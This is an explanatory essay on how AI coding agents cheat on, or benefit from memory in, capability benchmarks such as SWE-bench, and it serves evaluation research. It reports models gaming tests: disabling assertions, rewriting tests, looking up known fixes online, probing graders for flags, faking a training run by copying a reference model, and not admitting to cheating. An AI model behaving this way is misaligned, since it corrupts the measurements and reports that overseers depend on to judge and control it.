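# Memorized Solutions and Cheating in AI Capability Evaluations

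## What a capability score is meant to show

A capability evaluation tests what an AI model can do. An evaluator gives the model a set of tasks, counts how many it completes and reports the result as a score. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, a post for the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), Hamin and Edelman write that people use such scores to compare models, follow trends and decide whether a model is fit for real use. These uses assume that the model passed by doing the work. But sometimes a model passes because the solution was in its training data, because it came across the solution during the test, or because its output satisfied an automatic check without completing the task. Evaluators call some of this cheating, but they disagree about how much of it qualifies.

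### How an agent benchmark runs

Most of the trouble concerns agent benchmarks, which are sets of tasks that a model solves over many steps with tools such as a command line or a browser. Each task is called an item. Unlike a multiple-choice exam, which only asks for answers, an agent benchmark lets the model explore a working computer. This makes the test more realistic, but it also exposes the model to more material it could use to cheat.

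SWE-bench, one of the best-known agent benchmarks, consists of real bugs and feature requests from open-source software. To build it, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (*SWE-bench*, 2023) started from about 90,000 proposed code changes to 12 popular Python projects. They kept a change only if the project had accepted it, it resolved a reported issue, and it altered the project's tests. They then ran those tests with and without the change and required at least one to go from failing to passing. That left 2,294 items. Software engineers later reviewed 1,699 of them, and OpenAI published 500 as SWE-bench Verified (OpenAI, *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026).

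One of the 500, labelled django__django-11099, is small enough to follow from end to end. Django is a toolkit for building websites. Grosse, in *UsernameValidator allows trailing newline in usernames*, reported to its developers that Django would accept a username ending in a newline, the invisible character that starts a new line of text. Django compares each username with a pattern, and the pattern ended in a dollar sign. Programmers tend to read the dollar sign as "end of the text", but in Python it also matches just before a final newline, so "joe" plus a newline gets through. Grosse suggested ending the pattern with `\Z`, which matches only at the very end. The developers changed one line in each of two places:

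```
before:  regex = r'^[\w.@+-]+$'
after:   regex = r'^[\w.@+-]+\Z'
```

To turn this into a test item, SWE-bench gives the model the text of the bug report and Django's code from before the repair. It withholds the tests and the developers' own repair, which serves as the reference solution and is called the "gold patch". A later release of Django includes this kind of test in *test_validators.py*. The code must accept names such as "joe" and "jean-marc" and reject a list of bad names, including "trailingnewline" followed by a newline. The old code fails this check and the repaired code passes it. Other tests, a median of 51 per item across SWE-bench, pass before the repair and must still pass afterwards, to catch repairs that break something else.

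The harness is the software that gives the model its instructions and tools and runs it on the items. Here it sets up the old copy of Django, shows the model the bug report and carries out the model's commands. A model would probably search for the username pattern, open the file, edit two lines, try a username or two and stop. The transcript is the record of this work, including the model's messages, its tool calls and sometimes its reasoning. The grader is the procedure that afterwards decides whether the model has passed the item. It applies the model's edits to the old code and runs the hidden tests. If every test passes, the item counts as solved, and the score is the percentage of items solved.

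Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that an agent's score reflects the model and its harness working together, so changing the harness can change the score even when the model stays the same. The SWE-bench grader receives only the final code, so how the model arrived at it doesn't affect the score.

SWE-bench is no longer a good guide to the strongest models. In 2023, the best model in the original study solved 1.96% of the full set, without any agent tools. By February 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified was 80.9%, and OpenAI stopped reporting results on it, partly because models had seen solutions in training. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, then withdrew that recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* after estimating that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro were broken. But the username item still shows clearly how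 a score is produced.

### From the score to a claim about the model

Django's developers fixed the username bug years ago, so nobody needs a model to fix it. The score is useful only as evidence of how the model will do on bugs that nobody has fixed yet. Success on the test items should predict success on similar items that the model has not seen.

Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, call this the generalization inference and set out when it holds. They work with errors; the same argument in terms of passes runs as follows. Let s be 1 when the model passes an item and 0 when it fails. The score on n items is the average

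score = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) / n

and the quantity of interest is the expected value of s on a new item from the same population. The first is a sound estimate of the second if three conditions hold. The items must be independent of the model, which rules out training on them. They must be independent draws from one population. And there must be enough of them.

SWE-bench Verified meets the last condition reasonably well. With 500 items and a score of 80%, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 500), or about 1.8 percentage points. Adding items can't fix a failure of the first condition, however. Suppose that a model can fix half of all new bugs and already has the answers to a fifth of the benchmark, spread evenly over easy and hard items. It passes that fifth and half of the remainder, for a score of 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 60%. If the benchmark were ten times larger with the same share of known answers,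 the estimate would be more precise but still ten points too high.

Freiesleben and Zezulka accept that some dependence between model and test data is not very harmful, though it can widen the margin of error considerably. The dependence is more serious when the model has the answers.

Validity is the degree to which evidence supports the meaning given to a score. Freiesleben and Zezulka adopt the view from educational and psychological testing that validity belongs to an interpretation of a score, so it makes little sense to call a benchmark valid without saying what for. The same 80% score may be good evidence for one claim and poor evidence for another. METR (2026), a nonprofit evaluator, gives an example that doesn't involve cheating. It found that project maintainers would reject roughly half of the SWE-bench Verified solutions that pass the tests, for agents from mid-2024 to mid or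 late 2025. METR does not treat this as a fundamental limit on what the agents can do, since they had no chance to revise their work after feedback, as a human programmer would. But reading a 60% score as "this model resolves 60% of real issues to the maintainers' satisfaction" would overstate what the score shows.

For agent benchmarks, *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) splits the inference from score to skill into two conditions. Task validity requires that an agent can succeed at the task if and only if it has the skill being tested. Outcome validity requires that the grader reports a pass if and only if the agent succeeded. Either condition can fail unintentionally. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent that returns empty responses passes 38% of the time on the airline tasks of τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark.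 Some of the requests are impossible by design, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and the grader counts doing nothing as the right response, so an agent can pass these tasks without knowing the ticketing rules.

### Four unearned passes on one item

If the grader reports a pass on the username bug, the model could have got that pass in at least four ways without working out the repair.

A model that solves this item may have remembered the repair. Django's code and Grosse's report are both public, so a model trained on public code and web pages from after the repair may well have had both in its training data. Training exposure is the presence of an item, its solution or close copies of them in a model's training data. Memorization occurs when the model reproduces an exposed solution, or a telling detail of it, from what training stored. Exposure does not always lead to memorization,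 since models do not retain everything in their training data. For this item there is evidence of both. OpenAI found that Google's Gemini 3 Flash, prompted with the item's identifier and no other details of the task, wrote out the repair, including the file path and line numbers. The pattern it produced begins with `^`, as in the developers' final version, whereas Grosse had proposed `\A`, which suggests that the source was the repair itself.

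In an ordinary run, the transcript of a model that remembers the answer could look just like that of a competent programmer, who also opens the right file and changes two lines. Grosse's report nearly spells out the repair, so a model that remembered it might have managed without the memory. A pass therefore doesn't show whether the model remembered the repair or worked it out. In 2023, Jimenez and colleagues looked for signs of memorization by comparing results on items from before and after the start of that year. They found little difference for most models and concluded that models were unlikely to "cheat" by writing out a later version of the code. That was reasonable at the time, but every model in the comparison solved fewer than 5% of the items, so memory could have explained few successes.

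The model may instead have looked the answer up. Evaluators often leave the internet connected so that a model can install the software it needs, but the same connection lets it download the current version of Django, which has included the repair for years. CAISI found that OpenAI's o3 model looked up answers on SWE-bench Verified by downloading newer code from GitHub, or by installing a newer release of the library and reading the source. Sometimes a model can find the answer without a connection. *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, a report by Jain from the coding-tool company Cursor, describes agents that searched a project's bundled history for the later change that fixed the bug and then copied it. Human programmers look things up too, but as CAISI points out, they can't look up the repair for a bug that nobody has fixed yet.

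A third possibility is that the harness supplied the answer. For example, the harness might add a page of notes to the model's instructions, including one to end the username pattern with `\Z`. The model would then pass by following its instructions. In a real case, the team behind Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, removed an entry from its public ranking because the company that submitted it had stored encrypted solutions inside its agent.

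Solution access during the test means that the model gets an item's solution while the test runs, through search, leftover files or the harness. The lookup and the helpful harness are both examples. CAISI calls this "solution contamination". An evaluator can rule out training exposure by writing new items after the model's release, but if those items come from old bugs with published repairs, the model can still find the answers online during the test.

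Finally, the model may have passed the tests without fixing the bug. The only name the hidden tests try with a newline at the end is "trailingnewline". A patch that refuses any username containing that word would pass but still accept "joe" followed by a newline. A model would have to know or guess the test to write such a patch, but other items are easier to pass without a fix. CAISI describes one in which an assertion, a built-in check that stops the program when something is wrong, was failing under certain conditions. OpenAI's o4-mini passed by disabling the assertion and leaving the underlying fault in place. This is grader gaming, which means satisfying the grader without doing the task behind it. CAISI also caught several models trying the crudest version, rewriting the tests, which does not work on SWE-bench Verified because the scoring system restores the test files before grading.

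When a model remembers the repair, looks it up or gets it from the harness, the bug is gone and Django's developers could accept the patch. But that success doesn't show that the model has the skill being tested, which is a failure of what Zhu and colleagues call task validity. When a model games the grader, the patch passes although the bug is still there, which is a failure of outcome validity. Better tests would therefore catch the patch that refuses "trailingnewline", but not a correct patch recalled from memory.

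### Validity, rules and responsibility

Asking "did the model cheat?" about any such run means asking whether the score is valid, whether anyone broke a rule, and who is responsible. The answer to one of these questions does not determine the answers to the others.

Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* that a score supports a claim about a capability only if the benchmark makes that capability necessary for success. Ordinary searching or opening files can make the measurement invalid even when it breaks no rules. But a run still counts if the environment contains a solution file that the agent never uses.

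A model that downloads a newer Django breaks a rule only if its instructions forbid internet use. The pass is equally poor evidence of bug-fixing skill either way, which is why CAISI's *Background* judges validity by the evaluator's intent rather than the model's. A model can also break a rule and still earn its pass. For example, it might edit tests that its instructions forbid it to change, find that the edits have no effect, and then repair the username pattern properly.

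Responsibility may lie with the model or with whoever built the harness, ran the test, published the answers or chose the training data. Terminal-Bench scores an attempt as zero if the model exploits a loophole, but removes the whole entry if the people who submitted the agent gave it task-specific information. Intent can be hard to establish. One company whose agent setup included the tests for each task said this was an accident, and the Terminal-Bench team removed the entry and invited the company to resubmit. Responsibility for memorization is even harder to assign, because a model does not choose its training data, and a developer that collects public code in bulk will pick up Django's repair without thinking about SWE-bench.

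## How evaluators define cheating, and whether memory counts

Between December 2025 and July 2026, CAISI, METR and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) each published a definition of cheating. Their examples are all things a model does during a test, such as searching for an answer or tampering with the scoring. A remembered solution is harder to classify because the model may do nothing unusual.

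Suppose a model is given the username bug with no internet connection. The evaluator has removed all later code from the machine and asks for a repair without mentioning known solutions. The model opens the right file, replaces the dollar sign with `\Z` in both places because it remembers Django's own change, and stops. The tests pass. Did the model cheat by using a fix it remembered?

### Three definitions applied to one remembered repair

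In a June 2026 report on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR defined cheating as improving performance by exploiting bugs in the test environment or by using "strategies disallowed by the task", instead of solving the task within the expected constraints. In one of its examples, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The model that remembers Django's repair is probably not cheating by this definition. It exploited no bug and did nothing its instructions disallowed. Even if evaluators expect a model not to know the answer already, "constraints" most naturally means limits on what the model may do while it works, and it read the repair long before that.

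AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published a month later, counts behaviour as cheating only if the model takes an action that is out of scope for the task or explicitly forbidden by the rules. The model must also take that action to get its result by a route the task's designers did not intend, such as a shortcut. Recall could well count as an unintended route, since designers of bug-fixing tests don't intend for models to recite the fix. But it involves no out-of-scope action, because the task calls for opening a file and editing two lines.

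The same holds for the cybersecurity tests AISI had in mind, where a model must break into a simulated system and find a hidden string of letters and numbers called a "flag". A model that remembered a flag from a published walkthrough could submit it without breaking in, and submitting a flag is in scope.

When AISI labels an action cheating, it doesn't necessarily mean that the model intended to deceive, because models often described such actions as allowed when asked about them, and AISI thinks some may have misunderstood. The label can therefore apply to a model that breaks a rule openly or by mistake, but not to one that breaks no rule.

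Hamin and Edelman, writing for CAISI, define cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task "is intended to measure and its implementation", so that the model's solution undermines the test as a measurement. Rules play no part in this definition, and CAISI declines to ask whether a model understood, or should have understood, that its solution was unwelcome. The remembered repair fits the definition fairly well. The task is meant to measure bug-fixing, but the grader checks only the final code, so a model can pass by recalling the fix. The one obstacle is the word "exploits", which suggests a deliberate act. But if the model's intent is irrelevant, it is hard to see why exploiting a gap should require more than passing the task because of it.

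CAISI's treatment of guessing supports the same conclusion. On Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, models tried to guess flags by combining words from the challenge description. CAISI lists this under unsuccessful cheating, even though a guess uses no leaked information and attacks nothing. By that standard, submitting a remembered flag should also count as an attempt to cheat.

CAISI's definition of cheating is broad enough to include memory, but CAISI doesn't draw that conclusion. It sorts cheating into solution contamination and grader gaming, and recall is neither. The remembered repair doesn't game the grader, because it fixes the bug. It isn't solution contamination either, because CAISI explicitly separates that from the presence of benchmark data in a model's training data.

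CAISI may have left out memorized solutions because it was searching transcripts, where a remembered fix can look like ordinary work. The omission is still hard to defend in principle, since a score inflated by memory misleads readers just as one inflated by searching does. CAISI also objects that loopholes make comparisons unfair to models that keep to the intent of the task. Memorization is similarly unfair to models whose developers kept the benchmark out of the training data.

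### Reward hacking in training and at test time

Many people in the field say "reward hacking" where these three evaluators say "cheating". The online essay *Confusion around the term reward hacking* argues that the term covers two different phenomena, misspecified-reward exploitation and task gaming.

Misspecified-reward exploitation arises in reinforcement learning, where a developer has a model attempt tasks and strengthens whatever behaviour scores highly on a reward function, R. The developer would prefer a function R′ that rewards only the behaviour it wants, but has to use R. The model exploits the difference if it learns a strategy that scores well on R and badly on R′. In one example from the essay, a boat learned to spin in circles collecting power-ups instead of racing. Nobody can diagnose this kind of exploitation from the behaviour alone, because it depends on the trained model,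 R and R′ together.

Task gaming means taking a shortcut or cheating on a task set in the prompt. METR asked OpenAI's o1-preview to make a training script run faster without changing what the script did. After a few failed attempts, the model had the script copy a finished reference model and add random noise to simulate the effect of training. An evaluator can recognise this as task gaming without knowing how the model came to behave that way.

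Gaming tasks and exploiting a flawed reward often go together, since a flawed reward in training can teach a model to game tasks. But either can occur alone. A model that learns to flatter people because they rate flattery highly has exploited a flawed reward without gaming any task. Training a model on documents about reward hacking can lead it to game tasks even without a flawed reward. When an evaluator sees a model tamper with tests and calls it reward hacking, the term describes the behavior but doesn't show that a flawed reward caused it.

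Recalling a memorized solution is usually not misspecified-reward exploitation. A model that learned Django's fix while being trained to predict text from public code was not pursuing a reward. Text prediction could be treated as a kind of reward, but the essay rejects this as unnatural and unhelpfully broad.

The case would be different if the developer had used the username bug, or a close copy, as a reinforcement learning task. R would then reward any repair that passed the tests. The developer presumably wanted to reward repairs worked out from the code, so a model that learned to reproduce a stored repair would be exploiting the difference between what R rewarded and what the developer wanted. The model could make the same two-line edit at test time with either training history.

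Whether recall is task gaming depends on whose intention matters, and the essay uses the intention of the user who sets the task. A user who reports the username bug wants Django to refuse "joe" followed by a newline. The remembered repair does that, and few users would mind that the model had seen the answer before. An evaluator makes the same request in the same words but also wants evidence about whether the model can fix bugs that nobody has fixed yet. Recall satisfies the request and defeats only this further purpose, which isn't stated in the prompt. By contrast, a model that disables a failing assertion fails both the user and the evaluator. Recall is therefore not task gaming in the essay's sense, though it can spoil the measurement just as badly.

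### Stuart Green's conditions for cheating

People also use "cheating" as a term of blame, for students and card players. Could a model cheat in that sense by recalling a memorized solution? The legal scholar Stuart Green gives one of the few detailed accounts of cheating in *Lying, Cheating, and Stealing* (2006), a book about the moral wrongs behind white-collar crimes. On Green's account, quoted by Berman in *On the Moral Structure of White Collar Crime*, a cheat must "violate a fair and fairly enforced rule" and intend to gain an advantage over someone with whom he or she is in a "cooperative, rule-bound relationship".

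Green does not think cheating requires deception. His example is a driver who gets past a traffic jam by using the highway shoulder. Everyone can see it, and most people would still call it cheating. Arnold, in a review that shares the title of Green's book, *Lying, Cheating, and Stealing*, replies that the driver may be hoping to escape identification, but accepts that other examples would do. Fenwick (2011), in *The Moral Content of “White Collar” Crime*, finds an argument from one example inconclusive and notes that English dictionaries include some covertness in the meaning of the word. This disagreement matters little for memory, because adding deception as a third condition could only make it harder for recall to count as cheating.

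Plain recall already doesn't count as cheating because no rule forbids it. Green's treatment of luck also counts against calling it cheating. Fenwick reports that Green sees nothing morally wrong with trading shares on confidential information found by chance. A model trained on a vast collection of public code that included Django's fix is in a similar position, and it didn't choose the collection.

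In insider trading cases, courts have had to decide whether the wrong lies in having an informational advantage or in how the trader got it. According to *When Is it Wrong to Trade Stocks* (Green and Kugler, 2011), American law in its broadest form barred essentially all trading by people with non-public information, however they had obtained it. Under modern case law, liability depends on how the trader got the information. In *Chiarella v. United States*, an employee of a financial printer deduced the targets of planned takeovers from documents at work and bought shares in them. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction because possessing the information was not enough without a duty to the shareholders.

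People seem to draw a similar distinction. Green and Kugler describe a survey by Meir Statman in which only 5% of American finance professionals accepted a lawyer trading on a client's secret plans, while 72% accepted trading on an overheard conversation.

The older, broader rule is closer to how an evaluator should judge validity. If only one of two models has the answers, comparing them is invalid, wherever the answers came from. The modern rule is closer to how one would assign blame, since a model trained on public code has an advantage but did nothing wrong to get it.

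### When the prompt forbids known solutions

Suppose the evaluator adds an instruction not to use any solution the model already knows, and the model recites Django's repair anyway. Both METR and AISI would count this as cheating under their definitions, METR because the model used a disallowed strategy and AISI because it took a forbidden action to reach an unintended solution. METR remarks that the wording of prompts and task instructions can influence how often models cheat. Here the wording changes whether the same behaviour counts as cheating, and the score is as misleading as it was without the instruction.

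Green's account is more demanding, because it requires the rule to be fair and fairly enforced. A ban on using memorised solutions probably isn't fair. A model may reproduce a repair without any sign of recognising it, and it can hardly avoid using memories that it can't identify as memories. The bug report also nearly states the answer, so a competent programmer would reach the known solution too. A model that did recognise the repair would therefore have to fix the bug in some less obvious way, or leave it alone, to obey the rule.

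Enforcing the rule is a bigger problem. An evaluator reading transcripts would mostly catch the models that mention remembering the repair and miss those that don't, so the rule would penalize candour.

CAISI had a version of this problem with its prompt for CVE-Bench, a test in which models attack software through known vulnerabilities. The old prompt allowed models to use only the information, files and machines "provided to you". Taken literally, that would rule out everything a model learned in training, including how to program. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* reports a more mundane problem with the prompt, which also barred looking up additional details even though CAISI thought it quite reasonable for a model to download the target's source code, as human researchers often do. A model that did so would have violated the prompt's wording, but on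 Green's account it is hardly cheating to break a rule that the evaluator didn't want to enforce.

The new prompt permits the download and forbids looking up analyses or attack code, on the internet or through any tool. A model that remembers an attack looks nothing up, so it stays within the rules. CAISI advises evaluators to state all the rules they intend to enforce, and only those, which would make a ban on remembering hard to justify.

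A fairer rule could be based on insider trading law. As Fenwick explains, American insiders must either disclose what they know or abstain from trading. Evaluators could likewise prompt the model to report any task it recognises, and examine those items separately. Enforcement would still be a problem, since AISI found that models do not reliably admit to cheating when asked. But the model could comply without forgetting anything, so if it recognised the repair and did not report it, it would have broken a rule it was able to follow.

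Green's definition also requires intent. The best evidence of intent would be written reasoning in which the model identifies the repair as remembered, notes the rule against using it, and uses it anyway in order to pass. AISI has seen similar reasoning before other kinds of forbidden action, where a model considers whether a step would be cheating and then takes it. If the rule were also fair, such a transcript would bring recall close to Green's definition. Even then, the reasoning may not amount to intent in the sense Green has in mind for people. It is also unclear over whom the model is seeking an advantage, since it works alone on the bug and may not know of any competitors.

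A developer fits the definition much more easily. Companies that submit models to a public ranking are competing under shared rules. If those rules forbid training on the test items, and a company does it on purpose to move up the ranking, it has cheated by Green's standard, regardless of how one judges its model. A company that collected Django's repair along with the rest of the public code might get the same inflated score, but it would lack the intent.

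### Why invalidity and misconduct come apart

METR and AISI define cheating mainly by what the model did and what it was allowed to do, while CAISI defines it by the effect on the measurement. Behavior can meet either definition without meeting the other.

If the model repairs the username bug from memory and the prompt has no rule against known solutions, it has followed its instructions and committed no misconduct. The test result is still invalid, because a remembered repair is not good evidence of bug-fixing skill.

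A model can cheat and still produce a valid result. Suppose the rules of a cybersecurity test forbid attacks on the evaluation software, but a model probes that software to see if it will leak the flag. AISI lists this kind of probing among the common kinds of cheating it has observed. The probe reveals nothing, and the model then breaks into the target by the intended route, finds the flag and submits it. The model cheated by AISI's definition, and anyone thinking of giving it access to real systems should want to know that. But it also did the whole task, so the flag is as good a sign of hacking skill as it would have been without the probe.

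Under a strict reading of CAISI's definition, the model did not cheat in this second case, because its solution subverted nothing. Yet under the heading "unsuccessful cheating", CAISI describes attempts that never produced a pass, so there the word refers to the model's behaviour rather than the validity of the result. AISI's definition has the opposite problem, since it covers the failed probe but not the remembered repair. METR's, read strictly, seems to cover neither, because the probe did not improve the model's performance.

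The distinction also explains how two statements by AISI can both be true. AISI reports that every model it tested for cheating attempted it at least some of the time. It also reports that, to the best of its knowledge, no successful cheating has inflated its published results, because its staff review the transcripts by hand. Scores can be sound even when every model attempts to cheat, as long as the attempts fail or reviewers catch them.

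Transcript review works best for judging what a model did. To establish misconduct, an evaluator needs the instructions and a record of the model's actions, and a transcript contains much of this. Showing that a model passed a task from memory requires knowing what it had already seen.

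## When a model has seen the solution in training

The fix for Django's username bug is in Django's own code and in the many projects that keep their own copy of Django, so a large collection of public code probably contains it many times. In training, the model learns to predict each token from the text before it, and each copy makes the model slightly more likely to produce the fixed lines after similar code. The test item presents much of the same code, with the same file and the same bug, so the model may reproduce the fix from memory.

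They may also not come out, because the model stored only part of the solution or because nothing in the prompt brings it back.

### How many copies it takes

Developers of the leading models don't publish their training data, so outsiders can rarely count how many copies of a test it contains. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, a paper for the machine learning conference ICML, by training small models from scratch. They mixed web pages with copies of the test set of the MATH benchmark, which has 5,000 competition problems with worked solutions. The number of copies varied between models, from 0 to 1, 3, 10 and so on up to 3,162. Models of the same size trained on the same total amount of text. The largest had 344 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

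Models trained on 10 or fewer copies of the test solved almost nothing, like models that had never seen it. At around 100 copies, scores jumped to near the maximum. They fell back to practically zero when the researchers reworded the problems or changed only the numbers, which shows that the models had been reciting memorized solutions.

A single copy did have an effect, but on a different measure. Loss measures how little probability a model gives to the actual text of the reference solutions, so lower is better. It tends to fall with the amount of computing spent on training, C, along a curve of this form:

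L(C) = E + C₀ · C^(−α)

E is the floor that remains however much compute the developer adds. Schaeffer and colleagues estimated it at 3.594 for clean training data. Almost all the models that had seen even one copy of the test set fell below that. Taken literally, this means one copy helped more than unlimited training on clean text would, but the comparison relies on extrapolating a curve fitted to small models to infinite compute. They also note that the result may conflict with earlier work that called verbatim memorization from a single exposure an illusion.

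So one copy left a clear trace in the model but did not raise its score. The main reason is the length of the solution. Models write in tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and to recite a solution a model has to get every token right. If it has a 99% chance of getting each one right, it will complete a 100-token solution 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰) and a 400-token solution less than 2% of the time. A multiple-choice answer is only a few tokens long, so a model can recite it from a much weaker memory.

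With enough copies in the training data, accuracy can stop falling as solutions get longer, because the model's next-token predictions become more confident the further it gets into a memorized solution. Even then, accuracy can depend heavily on temperature, a setting that controls how often a model picks a less probable token. In the largest model, after training on 316 copies, raising the temperature from 0 to 1 cut accuracy by about 45% on solutions of up to 100 tokens and by nearly 100% on solutions of 400 tokens.

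Later training can also weaken the effect. Training on fresh text did so in this study, and *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) describes the same kind of forgetting, though it still reports a measurable gain for questions repeated 144 times. Training on MATH's separate training problems lowered loss on the test set for models that had seen fewer than 10 copies and raised it for those that had seen more, apparently because the latter forgot stored solutions faster than they learned to solve problems.

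These thresholds shouldn't be applied to a leading model, which can store far more and can also solve many of the problems honestly. But the general pattern suggests that Django's username repair, two short lines in a much-copied project, is about as easy to memorize as a solution can be. A repair that spans several files would be harder to reproduce from memory, but remembering one name from a repair is often enough.

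### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

In a February 2026 audit, OpenAI had at least six experienced software engineers review each of the 138 items in SWE-bench Verified that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). In 49 items, the tests required specific details of the code, sometimes as small as a single name, that the model had no reason to choose. In 26, the tests checked for features that were not in the task description. The other 7 had assorted problems.

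One of the 49 comes from pylint, a tool that checks Python code. The bug report is a request for a program to read type hints when it draws diagrams. The developers' fix happened to add a function called `get_annotation`, and the tests load that function by name. A programmer who met this request but called the function something else would fail. Another item comes from the mathematics library SymPy, where the developers had fixed three bugs at once. The task describes only one of them, but the tests check all three.

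Flaws like these should lower scores, but GPT-5.2 solved 31 items that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. On a 500-item benchmark, 31 items account for 6.2 percentage points, about as much as the best published score had risen in the previous six months.

A pass on a badly specified item can itself be evidence of exposure, because a model that hasn't seen the solution has little chance of passing. Bayes' rule gives the size of the effect:

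odds of exposure after a pass = odds before × P(pass | exposed) / P(pass | not exposed)

Suppose a model that has seen pylint's fix uses the name `get_annotation` half the time, and a model that hasn't seen it guesses the name once in fifty tries. A pass then multiplies the odds of exposure by 25. On an ordinary bug that exposed models fix 90% of the time and others 80%, a pass multiplies the odds by only 1.125. A flawed item can therefore be good evidence of exposure, even though it is a poor test of skill. The strength of that evidence depends on how hard it is to guess the detail missing from the task, which someone has to check for each item.

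OpenAI then tested for memorization directly. It gave GPT-5 each item's description, reference solution and tests. GPT-5 then questioned GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview over 15 turns, changing its approach as it learned what worked. One judge model rated how much new, task-specific detail each reply contained, and another checked that GPT-5 hadn't given the answer away. OpenAI staff reviewed the strongest examples that the company published. All three models reproduced parts of the original repairs or task descriptions.

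The examples vary in how much they prove. Gemini reproduced the username repair from the item's identifier alone, which is hard to explain unless it had seen the repair in training. GPT-5.2 was given a fragment of the description of another Django bug, in which the login code queried the database even when there was no username. OpenAI describes the reply as the exact reference solution, but GPT-5.2 put the two correct lines a few lines too early, where they would block logins on sites that identify users by, say, an email address. Claude quoted, word for word, a comment and four lines of code that the repair had deleted from Astropy, an astronomy library. In a real run the model would have the old code available anyway, so quoting it shows that Claude had memorized Astropy's source but not necessarily the repair.

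The probe's persistent questioning may also draw out more than a model recalls while working. OpenAI published examples but no overall rate. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports rates for four other models. Human experts revealed each bug report piece by piece, without the code, and noted when a model gave specific details it hadn't been told. Every model gave at least a relevant file name or symbol for more than 65% of the items in SWE-bench Verified, and part of the patch or its tests for more than 18%. The second figure is better evidence of memorized solutions, since someone who knows Django well can often name the right file from the bug report.

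### The replacement benchmark

When OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified, it recommended SWE-bench Pro partly because its probe had found fewer and milder cases of recall there, and none of a complete reference solution. It then audited SWE-bench Pro. An automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public items. AI investigators and a researcher confirmed 200 of these as broken (27.4% of the 731), while a separate team of engineers put the number of broken items at 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% were broken and therefore withdrew its recommendation.

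By then the best models were passing 80.3% of those items, up from 23.3% eight months earlier. According to the engineers, 9.4% of the benchmark's items are broken mainly because their tests check too little, which makes them easy to pass. Roughly another 25% have tests that are too strict or instructions that are incomplete or misleading. A model that failed all of this second group could score at most about 75%, so the best models must have passed some of them, whether by luck, by good inference from the surrounding code or by remembering details that the instructions left out. The audit doesn't establish which, and a low rate of verbatim recall doesn't rule out memory, since remembering a single name would be enough to pass.

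### From a recited fix to a learned skill

Training contributes to every pass on a programming task, because everything a model knows about programming came from training. Whether that contribution is a fault depends on how specific it was.

At one extreme, the model reproduces the fix from memory. Given the username bug, it writes the same two lines Django's developers wrote, without diagnosing the problem. Passing is therefore little evidence that it can fix other bugs.

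OpenAI's main example involves a remembered parameter name, which is less than a remembered solution. The SWE-bench item concerns Django's model formsets, which are sets of web forms for editing several database records at once. It asks for a way to let people edit existing records without creating new ones, and its tests require a parameter called `edit_only`. The code given to GPT-5.2 predated `edit_only`, but the model wrote in its reasoning that the parameter was "maybe added around 4.1 or 4.2" and that hidden tests would check the new behaviour. Django's release notes for version 4.1 list `edit_only` as new, and OpenAI took the reasoning as a sign that the model knew those notes.

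The name `edit_only` alone would have been weaker evidence than OpenAI suggests. Graham's original request, *Provide a way for model formsets to disallow new object creation*, complains that Django has no way to create an "edit only" view. Two developers later worked on the request before Django had settled on an answer. Rav (2016), in a mailing-list post under the same title, proposed calling the parameter `can_create`. A student developer, parthvpatil (2019), called it `edit_only` in *GSoC Task 6*. Since one of the two came up with the name without having seen the solution, a model's doing so shows little. The version number in GPT-5.2's reasoning does show that the model remembered the solution.

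It is also unclear what kind of memory this was. Django publishes its release notes for programmers to read, and a professional who had read them would be better at the job. The notes are neither the test item nor its fix, but they contain the detail needed to pass this item's tests.

General knowledge of the library is easier to defend. A model may know from training where Django keeps its validators, how formsets save records or how Python treats a dollar sign in a pattern. This knowledge makes the username bug easy and will make the next Django bug easier too, but it may not help with a company's private code. Chen and colleagues disguised the projects in SWE-bench Verified by renaming and rearranging their code while leaving the bugs in place, and success rates fell by 6 to 14.4 percentage points. Disguising the code didn't lower success on bugs newer than the models, which suggests that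 it removed an advantage without making the work harder. The result can't show whether that advantage came from memory of particular bugs or from familiarity with famous projects.

Training can also teach a model the style of a benchmark. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) trained models on examples that posed essentially the same problems as half the items in a benchmark, but in different words, and then tested them on both halves. On MuSR, a set of long reasoning puzzles, scores rose by about 20 points on both halves, although the models had seen nothing that matched the second. Scores on a related benchmark stayed flat. The researchers call this shallow generalization, but they acknowledge that the comparison is imperfect because the model scored close to chance on the related benchmark before this training.

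Learned skill is at the other extreme. A model trained on thousands of repairs may get better at tracing a fault to its cause, including in projects that were not in its training data. Evaluators hope to measure this skill, even if the username repair was among the training examples.

### Would the model have passed anyway?

A natural way to sort these cases is to ask whether the model would have passed without exposure to this item. *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (2021) turns the same idea into a definition, which compares models whose training data include an example with models whose data don't. For a test item x, it becomes

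advantage(x) = P(pass x | trained with x) − P(pass x | trained without x)

The average advantage over all items is the number of points that exposure added to the score.

Under this test, a pass can count even if the model recited the solution from memory. The username bug is easy enough that a good model would probably pass without the memory, so counting the pass does little harm. Counting a pass does more harm in the case of Pylint's `get_annotation`, because nearly every correct repair would fail if the model hadn't seen the solution.

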